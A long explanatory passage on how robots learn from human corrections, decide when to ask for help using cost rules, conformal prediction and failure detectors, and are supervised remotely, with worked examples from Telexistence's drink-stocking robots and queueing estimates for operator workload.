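Amin and colleagues used corrections on a much longer task, in which a robot folds a cardboard box, labels it and stacks it. They collected data in two rounds, each with 600 attempts in which the robot worked alone and 360 in which a person could step in. Afterwards the robot completed about twice as many boxes per hour. It folded and labelled about 90 percent of the boxes within the ten-minute limit, but still made some stacking mistakes.

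Besides making corrections, people judged whether each attempt had succeeded, and a separate model learned from these judgments to estimate how many steps remained. If its estimate falls from 100 steps to 80 while the robot takes only 10, the robot's actions have gained 10 steps. The method labels actions that gain enough as good and the rest as bad, and the robot's model learns from both.

The study can't show how much of the improvement came from the corrections. In a separate test with T-shirts and shorts, the same method raised output by 50 percent without corrections. Amin and colleagues see corrections mainly as a way to fix large mistakes. They write that taking over from the robot disrupts the task, and that even experts correct inconsistently and do not improve finer points such as speed.

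Even so, their method labels every human correction as good. *ROVE* treats corrections as mixed in quality, which seems more realistic. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* that results depended heavily on operators' habits. Their operators watched the robot for a while and then chose by intuition which situations to demonstrate.

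### When the person takes over

The recording starts when the person takes over. If the person takes over too early, most of the recording shows things the robot can already do. If the person waits for a mistake, the recording starts with them fixing the mistake and may miss the movement the robot needed to learn.

In *TimelyDAgger*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on a simulated drawer task. They varied only when the expert took over, keeping the amount of expert data the same. After retraining, the robot succeeded in 42 percent of attempts when the expert had taken over immediately and 78 percent when the expert had waited until step 80.

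They also compared corrections that began only after a failure with an equal amount of data from complete demonstrations. The corrections gave worse results in 12 of 15 simulated comparisons. But in these simulations, software made the corrections, and a fixed rule determined when it took over. A real supervisor might step in sooner. On a real robot that plugged in a cable, human corrections did better than complete demonstrations, and better still when they began at a better-chosen moment.

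Jiang and colleagues let people step in before the robot makes a mistake. The operator sees the gripper's planned path for the next 1.5 seconds in a headset and takes over if it looks wrong. While the person steers, the model keeps predicting what it would have done. Training then uses each rejected prediction as a bad example and the person's movement as a good one. With five correction sessions per task, a vision-language-action model succeeded 76.9 percent of the time on average, compared with 57.8 percent for the older method, in which people correct the robot without a preview and the model learns to imitate the corrections.

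Earlier timing does not explain all of that gain. In a separate comparison with another type of model, Jiang and colleagues changed the timing and the training method one at a time. Each figure comes from 25 attempts, so a single attempt shifts it by 4 percentage points.

| Task | Imitation only: late correction | Imitation only: early correction | With rejected motions: late correction | With rejected motions: early correction |
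|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a banana | 56% | 56% | 48% | 56% |
| Fold a towel | 48% | 40% | 36% | 68% |
| Put a carrot in a pot | 24% | 28% | 24% | 52% |
| Put a lemon in a drawer | 20% | 36% | 16% | 40% |

Early corrections gave no consistent advantage when the model only imitated them, but they helped on all four tasks when training also used the rejected motions. Mixing early and late corrections gave the best results for imitation and the worst for the method that used rejected motions, which never completed the carrot task with the mixture. A factory therefore can't assume that every correction its workers make will improve the robot, even if each one saves a box.

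Under both training methods, late corrections also led the robot to learn the repairs along with the task and perform them when nothing was wrong. Early corrections reduced these needless movements about tenfold.

### Failures that nobody notices

To correct the robot at Erlangen, a supervisor would have had to notice a small part under a manual before the attempt ended. The preview would not have helped much, because it shows where the gripper will go but not where a loose cable will end up.

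The motor robot in Pohang shows how corrections can miss a fault. During development, its engineers noticed that the model sometimes failed to recognise a finished insertion, so they recorded extra demonstrations in which the cable stayed fully inserted. In both failures during the production run, the model made the opposite error and reported success too soon. Kim and colleagues added automatic checks for such faults only after the run.

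Corrections also take longer to collect as robots improve. Two failures in five hours and ten minutes is one every 155 minutes, about five times as long as Bainbridge thought a person could watch attentively when little happens. A supervisor waiting to correct the next failure would probably have stopped paying attention by the time it came. Some methods therefore have the robot request a takeover. According to *Physical AI*, one such method, ThriftyDAgger, calls a person when a situation is unfamiliar or the task seems likely to fail.

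## Robots that decide when to ask for help

At Erlangen, a supervisor would have had to watch the robot constantly to know when to step in. For the robot to call the supervisor instead, its software needs a rule for when to call. The robot will make mistakes a person could have prevented if it calls too rarely, and use up the time automation was supposed to save if it calls too often.

### When a question is worth asking

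Suppose a packing robot has a 20 percent chance of failing at the next box by itself and a 2 percent chance if a person helps. A failure takes 10 minutes to clear up. A call for help takes 1 minute, including the time the person needs to get back to other work. Without help, the average time lost is 0.20 × 10, or 2 minutes. With help, it is 0.02 × 10 + 1, or 1.2 minutes, so the robot should call. If its chance of failing alone were only 8 percent, the average loss without help would be 0.8 minutes, and the robot should not call.

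In general, the robot should ask when

(p − h) × L > c

- p is the chance that the robot fails by itself.
- h is the chance that it fails even with help.
- L is the cost of a failure.
- c is the cost of interrupting someone, including any time the robot spends waiting.

Dividing by L gives p > h + c ÷ L, so in the example the robot should ask once its chance of failing exceeds 12 percent.

The rule does not send every hard case to a person. If a cable is hidden from all the robot's cameras, a helper who sees only the camera images may do no better than the robot. The harm from interrupting someone also depends on what else they are doing. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) accounts for the chance that a needless request will distract a supervisor from another robot or patient and cause a failure there.

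The hardest number to obtain is usually p, because a model's own confidence can be badly wrong.

### Conformal prediction and KnowNo

Conformal prediction deals with unreliable confidence by checking it against cases with known answers. It produces a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen average rate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to use conformal prediction for robots that plan with a language model, in a system called KnowNo.

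Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. KnowNo works as follows:

1. A language model proposes up to four possible next steps, labelled A to D. Software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model chooses among the letters, and the software records its confidence in each. Comparing whole sentences would work badly, because a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length.
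3. The software removes every option whose confidence is below a threshold.
4. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

The software sets the threshold using calibration cases, in which a person has already marked the right option. Each case gets a score of 1 minus the model's confidence in the right option, so a high score means the model did badly. With n cases and an error allowance of ε, the software sorts the scores from smallest to largest and uses the one at position (n + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up, as the threshold.

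With 19 cases and an allowance of 15 percent, the cutoff is the 17th smallest score, since 20 × 0.85 = 17. If that score is 0.62, every option with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.62, or 0.38, is kept. Suppose the model gives the plastic bowl 0.50, the metal bowl 0.41 and a third option 0.09. Both bowls are kept, so the robot asks which one the person means. If the plastic bowl had 0.80, it would be the only option left and the robot would go ahead without asking.

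If the new case comes from the same source as the 19 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 20 scores. The method keeps the right option whenever that score is no higher than the 17th smallest old score. This is true in 17 of the 20 places, so the method keeps the right option 85 percent of the time.

This argument does not require the model's confidence to be accurate. With a poor model, the robot asks for help more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced their language model with GPT-3.5, which favoured certain answer letters whatever the question, the plans were still right 87 percent of the time, but the robot would have asked for help in 86 percent of cases instead of 67 percent.

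### KnowNo's results

In simulation, a robot arm moved blocks and bowls in response to vague instructions, such as "a few blocks" or "next to the green bowl". With a target success rate of 85 percent, KnowNo came closer to the target overall than the other methods, including a simpler rule that keeps adding options until their confidences sum to the target. At some success levels, KnowNo needed up to 24 percent less help than this rule.

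Ren and colleagues also tested two real robots. An arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, only some of which it had been given, with a target of 75 percent. A mobile robot worked in an office kitchen with a target of 85 percent.

| Task and method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting food, simpler rule | 76% | 72% | 100% |
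| Sorting food, no help | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, simpler rule | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | 0% |

Help nearly doubled the share of sorting tasks that the arm completed, but the arm asked for help in 92 percent of trials. The guarantee covers all the steps of a sorting task together, because the calibration uses the model's lowest confidence at any step. The instructions were deliberately ambiguous, so a robot with clearer orders would ask less often, but KnowNo still would not make a factory robot nearly independent.

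### What the guarantee leaves out

The 85 percent is an average over all cases. If one order in ten involves a dangerous object, the robot could get every one of those wrong and still meet the target, as long as it gets no more than about 5.6 percent of the others wrong.

It is also an average over possible sets of calibration cases. A factory has only one set, which may be unrepresentative by chance. With 19 cases and a target of 85 percent, the true rate has about a one in nine chance of being below 75 percent. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases, which reduces this variation to a couple of percentage points. They also tightened the threshold so that the target would hold for 99 percent of calibration sets. Labelling 400 cases took about an hour and a half for single decisions and four hours for tasks with several steps.

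New cases also have to resemble the old ones. If a warehouse starts selling a new kind of packaging, the ranking argument no longer applies, and the method does not detect the change.

The robot's success also depends on the person answering correctly. If the robot asks for help in two thirds of cases and the person gets one answer in ten wrong, success falls by up to 7 percentage points. Wrong answers seem most likely when the robot asks often, since people may then start approving its suggestions without checking them.

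Finally, the guarantee covers the choice of plan but not its execution. In the kitchen, the robot had the right plan 87 percent of the time but completed only 76 percent of the tasks.

### Detecting a failure during the movement

A learned policy like the one at Erlangen doesn't produce a list of options to choose from. Failure detectors for such policies instead calculate a score while the robot moves, and raise an alarm if the score gets too high.

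In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a model on successful demonstrations to predict how the camera image should change after a given series of movements. A score measures how badly the real image fits the prediction. To set the threshold, they recorded the highest score in each of 19 successful runs and applied the same formula as KnowNo with an allowance of 5 percent. Since 20 × 0.95 is 19, the formula selected the 19th-lowest of these scores, which was the highest.

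Researchers tested the detector on four tasks resembling surgery, such as picking up a needle. Two of the tasks were in simulation and two were on a real surgical robot. With a camera on the robot's wrist, the detector caught 306 of 320 failures (95.6 percent) and raised a false alarm in 2 of 80 successful runs (2.5 percent). On average, the alarm came about a second after the failure began. With a fixed camera that viewed the whole workspace, the detector caught only 46.2 percent of failures.

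Most of these failures were staged, for example by making the gripper open. The detector missed 3 of the 230 staged failures but 11 of the 90 that happened on their own, or about one in eight. The miss rate for unstaged failures is the better guide to real use.

Other detectors use the policy's internal activity. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) separated this activity into features they could name, such as "gripper near bowl" or "about to close the gripper". In simulated tasks with π0.5, their detector caught 99 percent of failures with 3 percent false alarms. On a real arm that put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, the best version caught 8 of 11 failures with one false alarm. In a second task, stacking cups, it missed every failure that involved the first cup.

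The drop occurred partly because the operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, which left little data on failures for training the detector. Careful supervision therefore makes it harder to train a detector that might take over some of the supervisor's work.

This detector also writes a short note on what went wrong, which could help the person who answers the call. For example, if the policy prepares to close the gripper while the feature for being near the bowl is inactive, the detector can report that the policy prepared to close it too early. But the notes were correct for only 3 of the 8 stove failures the researchers could check, so a helper who trusted them would often look for the wrong problem.

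### Unfamiliar scenes and confident mistakes

Many detectors treat an unfamiliar scene as a warning sign. *EqC* (2026) points out that a robot may cope well with a scene it has never seen, in which case an alarm causes a needless takeover. The robot may also fail in a familiar scene because a part slips.

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines two signals. One measures how unusual the policy's internal activity is compared with its training data. The other measures whether successive plans agree. The policy plans further ahead than it moves before planning again, so each new plan overlaps the previous one, and if the overlapping parts keep differing, the robot is probably in trouble. In tests on six real tasks, each signal worked well on some, and the combination was reliable on nearly all. It can still miss confident failures, such as stopping early or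 ignoring an instruction. At Erlangen, a robot that smoothly packed a bag but left a cable on top might not have triggered either signal.

Failure detectors also become less reliable when conditions change. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), thresholds from normal runs still worked in simulation after a camera bump, but on real robots, thresholds set for the new conditions worked better. *SAFECAST* (2026) includes deliberately altered scenes in training and calibration to reduce this problem.

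### When an alarm costs more than it saves

When a robot rarely fails, even a false-alarm rate of 2.5 percent can produce more false alarms than correct ones. The motor robot in Pohang failed in 2 of 324 operations. A detector with that false-alarm rate would have raised about eight false alarms and caught at most two failures.

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) worked out when alarms are worth acting on. They ran two vision-language-action models in simulation, saved the simulator's state every few steps, and restarted it from those points more than 128,000 times to see what different responses would have achieved.

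In their main cost test, every alarm stopped the robot, and the task started again from the beginning. They measured costs in resets and assumed that one reset costs as much as ten ordinary successful attempts. For one model, with an alarm that sounded when the arm had made no progress for a while, their figures imply the following for 1,000 attempts:

| | Number | Effect of each, in resets | Total |
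|---|---|---|---|
| Failures stopped early | 121 of 137 | saves 0.09 | saves 10.8 |
| Successful attempts stopped by mistake | 63 of 863 | costs 1.24 | costs 77.7 |

The alarm caught 88 percent of failures but still had a net loss of about 67 resets. To break even, it could have mistakenly stopped only 8 or 9 successful attempts, or 1 percent of them. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would break even only if it mistakenly stopped no more than about 3 percent of successful attempts. The researchers had set the threshold to give 5 percent false alarms, but the rate on new attempts was 7.25 percent. A plain timer that stopped every attempt after 168 steps lost much less than this alarm and did about as well as never intervening.

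The result depends heavily on what the robot does after the alarm. When it instead opened its gripper if necessary, backed off and tried again, the extra cost fell to between a third and a thirteenth of its earlier level, though no detector clearly beat doing nothing. In 32 of one model's 66 failures, neither carrying on nor backing off had a good chance of success at any point. In the other failures, the last point at which either had a good chance was typically around step 64, but the alarm came at step 133 on average.

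The calculation also understates the benefit of alarms that prevent damage. Every failure in the simulation was a robot running out of time, so stopping early saved only time. L would be far larger if the robot were about to drop a carton of glass. A quick answer from a person may also cost much less than a full reset. On deliberately weakened robots, which failed more often, one detector reduced costs in three of six tests. An alarm that saves money when a factory installs a robot may therefore stop doing so as the robot improves.

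### Learning from past interventions

None of the detectors so far estimates h, the chance that the robot fails even with help. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a model to account for it. Their robot explores unknown ground, and when it gets stuck, a remote supervisor can place a waypoint on the map for it to follow.

The model learned from records of 134 simulated missions and from additional simulated interventions. At each moment it either lets the robot carry on or sends an alert. Two extra outputs predict how much progress the robot will make with and without an intervention. During training, an alert earns 6 to 11 points if the person's help leads to progress and loses 1 point if it does not. These points correspond to L and c in the cost rule, but the researchers chose them without measuring the burden of an interruption.

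Twenty people, mostly novices, then supervised a real four-legged Spot robot outdoors while also checking photographs of objects it had found. Each completed three ten-minute sessions in random order. One session had no alerts. Another used fixed thresholds, which triggered an alert if the robot had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or covered no new ground in 10 seconds. The third used the learned model.

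| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed thresholds | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The robot explored 14 percent more ground with learned alerts than with fixed thresholds. There were also a third fewer alerts, and people reported less workload. They did not rate the learned alerts as clearly more useful, and they trusted the robot about equally in all three sessions. Some said alerts helped most while they were busy with the photographs.

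The evidence on experts comes only from simulation. The researchers modelled novices and experts on the recorded behaviour of 27 people, and the simulated users answered every alert immediately. Compared with fixed thresholds, learned alerts raised the explored area from 190 to 217 square metres with novices and from 199 to 232 with experts. There is no sign that the alerts hinder experts, but real experts might ignore them or step in before they come.

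The simulation also included a simpler learning method that evaluates each alert separately, ignoring its later effects. It reached 206 square metres with novices and 224 with experts, achieving more than half of the improvement in both cases. The outdoor study did not include this method, so it can't show whether the more complex model was necessary.

### Asking when somebody is free

The value of c also changes from minute to minute, and a robot whose software ignores this can ask for help when c is highest. In *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help*, Siwek and Świetlicka (2026) simulated two delivery robots using 33,079 real transport requests from a hospital in Freiburg, Germany. Somebody has to load each robot, unload it and sometimes clean it, so sending a robot means asking for help several times.

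Dispatch software assigned each request to a robot or a human transporter. One version forecast how much staff time the robot would need and how this would delay other deliveries. It reduced lateness compared with a version that ignored the robot's need for help. The second version tended to give robots urgent samples when all the transporters were busy, and the robots then had to wait for help from those same transporters.

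The forecast did not fully solve the problem. Where transporters had to help the robots, 46 percent of robot trips began when no transporter was free, compared with 18 percent when software sent about the same number of robots at random. The forecasting software aimed to reduce lateness, and a robot seemed most useful for that when the queue was long, which was also when everyone was busy.

Siwek and Świetlicka then added a simple rule that the software could send a robot only if someone was free to load it and someone was free to receive it. Calls to staff fell from 6.5 to 3.6 a day, and the robots' total waiting time fell from 36 to 16 minutes a day. Deliveries were also less late, although they were least late when no robots were used.

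Most of the improvement came from making fewer robot trips, 1.4 a day instead of 2.6. The staff time saved also fell, from 12 minutes a day to 6.5. The simulated workers became unavailable on a regular half-hourly cycle and answered every call, but in an emergency, nurses may all become busy at once. Even so, the condition is easy to explain and needs only up-to-date information on who is free. A factory could apply the same check to any robot request that can wait.

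### Fixed, calibrated and learned triggers

| | Fixed threshold | Calibrated threshold | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | No new ground in 10 seconds | KnowNo, the surgical detector | The Spot robot's model |
| What people provide | A number | Known cases and an error allowance | Records of past help and a reward for each outcome |
| What it controls | When a measured value triggers a call | The average rate of one kind of error | The balance between progress and alerts |
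| Considers whether help will work | No | No | Yes |
| Main weakness | Ignores the situation | Fails when conditions change | May not suit new people or places |

A fixed threshold is the best choice when a sensor or program can detect the problem directly, as when Vulcan finds no safe way to take out an item. Workers can predict when the robot will ask for help, and a technician can check the threshold in a minute. Calibration makes more sense when the signal is a confidence score whose meaning nobody knows in advance, and the work stays similar long enough to collect cases. Learned alerts seem worth the effort mainly where the usefulness of help varies a lot and the company already records interventions.

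A company can also combine these approaches, for instance by calibrating a failure detector and holding its less urgent calls for help until someone is free.

### Who chooses the error allowance

KnowNo lets the user set the error allowance, which determines how many mistakes a company accepts in return for fewer interruptions. Engineers can calculate the threshold from the allowance, but someone responsible for both the mistakes and the staff time should choose the allowance itself. Under Ono's scheme, executives as well as system designers would make that choice.

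Whoever chooses the error allowance has to know which error it limits. KnowNo's 15 percent allowance limits wrong actions, while the surgical detector's 5 percent allowance limits only false alarms in successful runs, not missed failures. A manager who heard that the detector was "calibrated to 95 percent" could easily believe that it catches 95 percent of failures.

The cost rule gives a basis for the choice. Suppose a question takes 30 seconds of a person's time and the person always answers correctly. If putting a toy in the wrong place wastes one minute, the robot should ask only when its chance of a mistake exceeds 50 percent. If putting a metal bowl in the microwave causes damage worth 1,000 minutes of work, the robot should ask when that chance exceeds 0.05 percent. One allowance can't suit both tasks, so a company would have to calibrate dangerous tasks separately. That takes many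 more cases, because the smallest allowance that n cases can support is 1 ÷ (n + 1). Nineteen cases can support an allowance of 5 percent, but an allowance of 0.1 percent needs 999.

Some detectors use two signals to predict when a robot will fail. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), a detector that raised an alarm only when both signals were present still predicted 91 percent of failures, and it gave fewer false alarms than one that needed only one signal. The paper suggests raising an alarm on either signal where a failure could hurt someone or damage expensive equipment.

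The company then has to check the actual rate. One detector in Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues' study had a target of 5 percent false alarms but produced 26.5 percent on new attempts. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) recommends reporting a robot's success rate together with how often it stops or asks for help, the detector used and the calibration data, because a different threshold can change the results considerably.

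These detectors are unsuitable for protecting people, whatever allowance is chosen. A safety function at performance level d may fail dangerously at most once in a million hours, while the surgical detector missed one natural failure in eight. Seligmann and colleagues warn that their detector offers no formal safety guarantee and that nobody should rely on it alone around people. Speed limits and protective stops are still needed to protect people, whether or not the robot asks for help.

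## Remote operators who take over when a robot fails

A robot that signals for help at the right moment still needs a person to respond. That person may be in another country, as long as they can see through the robot's cameras and steer its arm. Engineers call it teleoperation when a person directly controls a robot, whether from beside the machine or from far away.

The Tokyo company Telexistence has built a business on remote takeover. Its robots stock drinks in the refrigerated back rooms of Japanese convenience stores, and people in Manila take control when something goes wrong. The task is similar to warehouse work because an arm picks up packaged goods and puts them on a shelf, day and night.

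### Robots in Tokyo, operators in Manila

In 2021, Telexistence installed an early model of its drink-stocking robot at a FamilyMart store. A store employee loads cans and bottles onto a stock shelf, and the robot scans the sales shelves, calculates where to grip a drink, plans a path and puts the drink in place. Telexistence said at the time that if this fails, the system switches from automatic control to "Telexistence mode" and an operator completes the job over the internet. For example, a drink may have fallen over or ended up in the wrong place. According to The Robot Report, the operator fixes the problem without involving anyone in the store.

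Human Progress' *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run by Workers in the Philippines* quotes a 2025 report by the news site Rest of World on remote operators. About 60 operators at the company Astro Robotics monitored robots in more than 300 stores around the clock. When a robot dropped a can, an operator would put on a virtual-reality headset and recover it with joysticks.

Telexistence describes the handover through the repair, but not who switches the robot back to automatic control or what that person checks first. The safety rules for a fenced robot cell cover both in detail.

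The best figures on how often people step in come from Telexistence's chief executive, Jin Tomioka, in The Worldfolio's *Telexistence* (2024). By then the robots had restocked more than seven million items. The last column applies Tomioka's percentages to a store that needs 1,000 drinks a day, roughly the number the company gave in 2021.

| Who completes the task | Share | Drinks per day |
|---|---|---|
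| The robot alone | 96% | 960 |
| A remote operator | 2.9% | 29 |
| Neither | 1.1% | 11 |

Tomioka does not explain what happens to the last 11 drinks. Presumably an employee deals with some of them. *FamilyMart’s “physical AI” robot workers getting chilly reception in Japan* (Master Blaster, 2026) includes an online comment from someone who claimed to have worked with the robot and complained that it failed often, and that each failure meant using an iPad or calling someone. One anonymous comment can't establish a failure rate, but it is a reason to doubt that store staff are never involved.

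The number of robots per operator is less clear. Holistic News' *AI Is Taking Cashier Jobs*, which also draws on Rest of World, puts it at up to 50. The staffing figures suggest fewer. If the 60 operators are the entire staff and each works 40 hours a week, about 14 are on duty at any time, with about 21 robots each. At 29 repairs per robot per day, each operator would handle 25 repairs an hour. With 50 robots, each would handle 60 an hour, which is possible only if the average repair takes well under a minute. Fifty may be the most that one person watches during quiet hours.

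### Why the wait grows so quickly

Suppose each robot calls for help once an hour on average, and each call takes the operator one minute on average. Forty robots then need 40 minutes of help an hour, and 50 robots need 50 minutes. Either number seems manageable, since the operator still has time to spare. But calls arrive at random, so several may come together, and some take much longer than a minute. If both the arrivals and the durations are random in the way that standard queueing theory assumes, the average wait before help begins is

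W = s × b ÷ (1 − b)

- W is the average wait.
- s is the average time the operator spends on a call.
- b is the share of the time that the operator is busy.

With 40 robots, b is two thirds, so the wait is 1 × 0.667 ÷ 0.333, or 2 minutes. With 50 robots, a quarter more, b is five sixths and the wait is 5 minutes, two and a half times as long.

| Robots per operator | Operator busy | Average wait | One call in 100 waits longer than |
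|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 1 min | 8 min |
| 40 | 67% | 2 min | 13 min |
| 50 | 83% | 5 min | 27 min |
| 55 | 92% | 11 min | 54 min |

The formula somewhat overestimates waits because it assumes that calls keep coming at the same rate however many robots are already waiting, although a stopped robot can't fail again. Allowing for this reduces the average wait to about 1.5 minutes with 40 robots and 2.8 minutes with 50. But the formula also assumes that robots fail independently, which tends to make its estimates too low. If a supplier changes the shape of a bottle, or a network fault interrupts ten robots at once, ten calls arrive together and the last robot waits about nine minutes even if the operator was free.

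In the simple model, the average wait falls from 5 minutes to 2.3 if two operators share 100 robots instead of each looking after 50, because neither sits idle while the other has a queue. This is an advantage of a remote centre over on-site minders, who can't help with a sudden rush in another building. An operator in Manila can switch from one store to the next in seconds.

The number of robots one person can serve also depends on how often they fail. Amazon's picking robot failed to complete about five requests an hour. If a remote operator had to spend a minute on each, eight stations would produce as many calls as the 40 robots in the example. Amazon avoids a queue because the robot passes the item on instead of waiting for an answer.

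### Waiting safely for half an hour

A designer who plans for the average wait will allow too little time. In the example with 50 robots, the operator receives 1,200 calls a day, of which about 12 wait longer than 27 minutes and roughly one waits longer than 40. The robot has to be able to wait safely for at least that long, and longer if the operator falls ill or the connection fails.

A robot that stocks drinks in a cold room can stand still while it waits for a remote operator, and the worst result is usually a gap on the shelf. Waiting is riskier for an arm that holds a heavy carton by suction, because the pump has to keep running, so the arm should put the carton down before it calls an operator. A mobile robot should first leave the aisle if it can, since other machines may otherwise queue behind it.

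A waiting state may also be safe only for a short time. *Designing for Robot Wranglers* (Porfirio, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) describes two small humanoid robots that answered questions at a university help desk. A software fault occasionally froze a robot's conversation while its arms kept gesturing until someone reset it. A team member was usually nearby and did so quickly. One day the person in charge went to a meeting when nobody else was available, and returned to find that the robot had frozen and its joints were overheating.

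A timer that starts when a robot calls for help can move the robot to a more stable state if nobody answers. *ROSA* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) describes factory software that lets engineers set such responses beforehand. They can specify what each robot does when a safety model raises a warning, when an answer from the server arrives too late, or when a task fails. The robot may stop, return to a safe position, send its request again, retry the task or call a person. The software makes the engineers' choices explicit but doesn't ensure that they are good.

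### Delay, lost connections and blind spots

A remote operator always sees the robot's surroundings after a delay. Light in an optical fibre takes about 15 milliseconds to cover the 3,000 kilometres between Tokyo and Manila, and cameras, video compression and network equipment add more. According to Telexistence's *小売事業向け飲料陳列ロボット「GHOST」による店舗業務の省人化*, its current robot, Ghost, can use a wired, Wi-Fi or mobile connection with very low delay, but the company gives no figure.

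If sending the image to the operator and the command back takes 0.3 seconds in total, an arm moving at 250 millimetres per second travels 7.5 centimetres before even an instant reaction takes effect. Operators can compensate by moving the arm a short distance, stopping, and waiting for the image to update, but this makes every repair longer. In the example with 50 robots, lengthening the average repair from 60 to 66 seconds would increase the average wait from 5 minutes to 12.

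Delay matters less if the operator decides what the robot should do and the robot controls its own movement. The supervisor of the four-legged Spot robot, for instance, placed a waypoint on a map and the robot walked there. A drinks operator might mark a fallen bottle in the image and let the robot calculate the grasp. This would not work if the robot had called for help because it could not find a grasp.

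When the connection fails completely, a remote stop command can't reach the robot, so the robot has to detect the loss and stop by itself. Manila Bulletin's *Transforming work* (2023) named internet connectivity as one of Astro Robotics' challenges. Porfirio and colleagues describe preparing for a possible disconnection at a university fundraising event, where one of them steered a robot across a stage about a metre high. They feared that the robot would lose its wireless connection and roll off the edge, so they had the organisers add a raised lip and programmed the robot to stop when its sensors detected the lip. Preparing for the event, including rehearsals, took about ten hours, for four and a half minutes of remote control.

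When the connection returns, the robot should discard any delayed commands, because the scene may have changed since the operator sent them. The operator also needs to know that the video is live again, since a frozen image of a stationary robot looks just like a current one. A running clock in the corner of the image would show whether it is live.

Even with a perfect connection, a remote operator sees only what the cameras show. A worker who resets a fenced cell should stand where the whole danger zone is visible, but an operator in a headset may see only a shelf and a gripper, and not the area behind them. In a convenience store, an employee might be reaching in to load bottles. A remote operator therefore can't replace the speed limits and protective stops on the robot itself. The rule that a person within reach of the arm can take sole control matters even more here, because the operator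 in Manila may not know that anyone is there.

### Taking over without having watched

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014). With more automation, people performed better and had less work while the system worked, but they performed worse and understood the situation less well when it failed. These harms were most likely when the automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions, as all the robots discussed here do.

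The results support Bainbridge's argument that good automation can leave people badly prepared for its failures, but they predate robots with learned policies and do not establish how well a remote operator copes. Bainbridge worried about skills that fade without use. An operator with 21 drinks robots would perform about 200 repairs in an eight-hour shift, so lack of practice is unlikely to be the problem. The difficulty is that each call may come from a different store, where the failure began before the operator was looking.

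In the Spot study, a recent experiment on robot supervisors, learned alerts lightened the supervisors' workload, but each person watched only one robot, for ten minutes at a time. Someone who switches among dozens of robots for a whole shift might respond differently. Testing this would require varying the number of robots as well as the alerts.

Designers can still help operators understand a call faster. The robot could send a replay of the ten seconds before it stopped, along with the action it was attempting. If that shortened the average call from 60 seconds to 40, the average wait with 50 robots would fall from 5 minutes to 50 seconds, so a replay could save far more robot time than operator time.

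### Reset the robot or find the cause?

Some failures need a person on the spot. Companies have begun to call this person a robot wrangler, someone who sets up the robot, monitors it and deals with its faults. Porfirio and colleagues searched the research literature for the term and found 36 relevant papers, only four of which described diagnosing and fixing faults as part of the job. They suspect that wranglers do this work more often than researchers report it.

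To fill the gap, they described cases from their own work and one imagined case in a hospital. The clearest case is a help-desk robot that overheated. The person who found it let the joints cool, restarted it and put it back to work with the fault still in its software. Another failure would only have meant discarding some data, so taking the robot out of service for a proper repair seemed worse. Finding and fixing the cause took several more days of reading sensor logs.

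A hat shop in Japan divided the work of supervising a robot between a local assistant and a remote expert. The assistant, who usually had no training in robotics, stopped the robot when a child ran towards it and used a manual to handle common errors. If the manual did not cover a problem, the expert connected to the robot. If the expert could not solve it quickly, they gave the assistant a temporary fix and then searched the logs for an explanation.

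This division makes sense because the right choice depends on how many robots the fault affects. Suppose a fault stops a robot once a day, a reset takes one minute, and finding the cause takes 24 hours of an engineer's time. With one robot, the investigation would take almost four years to save as much time as it used. With 50 robots that share the fault, it would take 29 days. A minder responsible for a single robot is therefore right to reset it, but the company should investigate when 50 minders keep resetting the same fault. Somebody has to count the resets across all the robots, and each robot has to save its logs before a restart erases them.

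Porfirio and colleagues recommend tools that line up video, sound and logs from the same moment, and shared records that let a local minder pass a problem to an expert. They base this on a literature review and personal experience, not an experiment, and none of their cases come from manufacturing. Factories have an additional reason to look for the causes of recurring faults. As the accident at Ajin showed, clearing a fault may mean entering a robot's cell, which exposes someone to danger each time.

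### A bridge to autonomy or hidden labour

Tomioka defends remote operation as a practical compromise in *AIロボット社会実装の現在地*, an interview published by Globis Capital Partners, an investor in Telexistence. Tomioka argues that robot engineers tend to want full automation, and that insisting on it makes a robot very hard to turn into a business. Telexistence instead uses people to do what AI can't yet do, so its robots can work in real stores, where the company learns things it could not learn in a laboratory.

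Telexistence (2026) also expects its robots to need less help as they gain experience. The company calls remote operation an entry point to physical AI because every intervention adds to the data it uses to train its own robot model. The box-folding and motor-cable robots suggest that training on corrections can work, though the benefit depends on when and how people make them.

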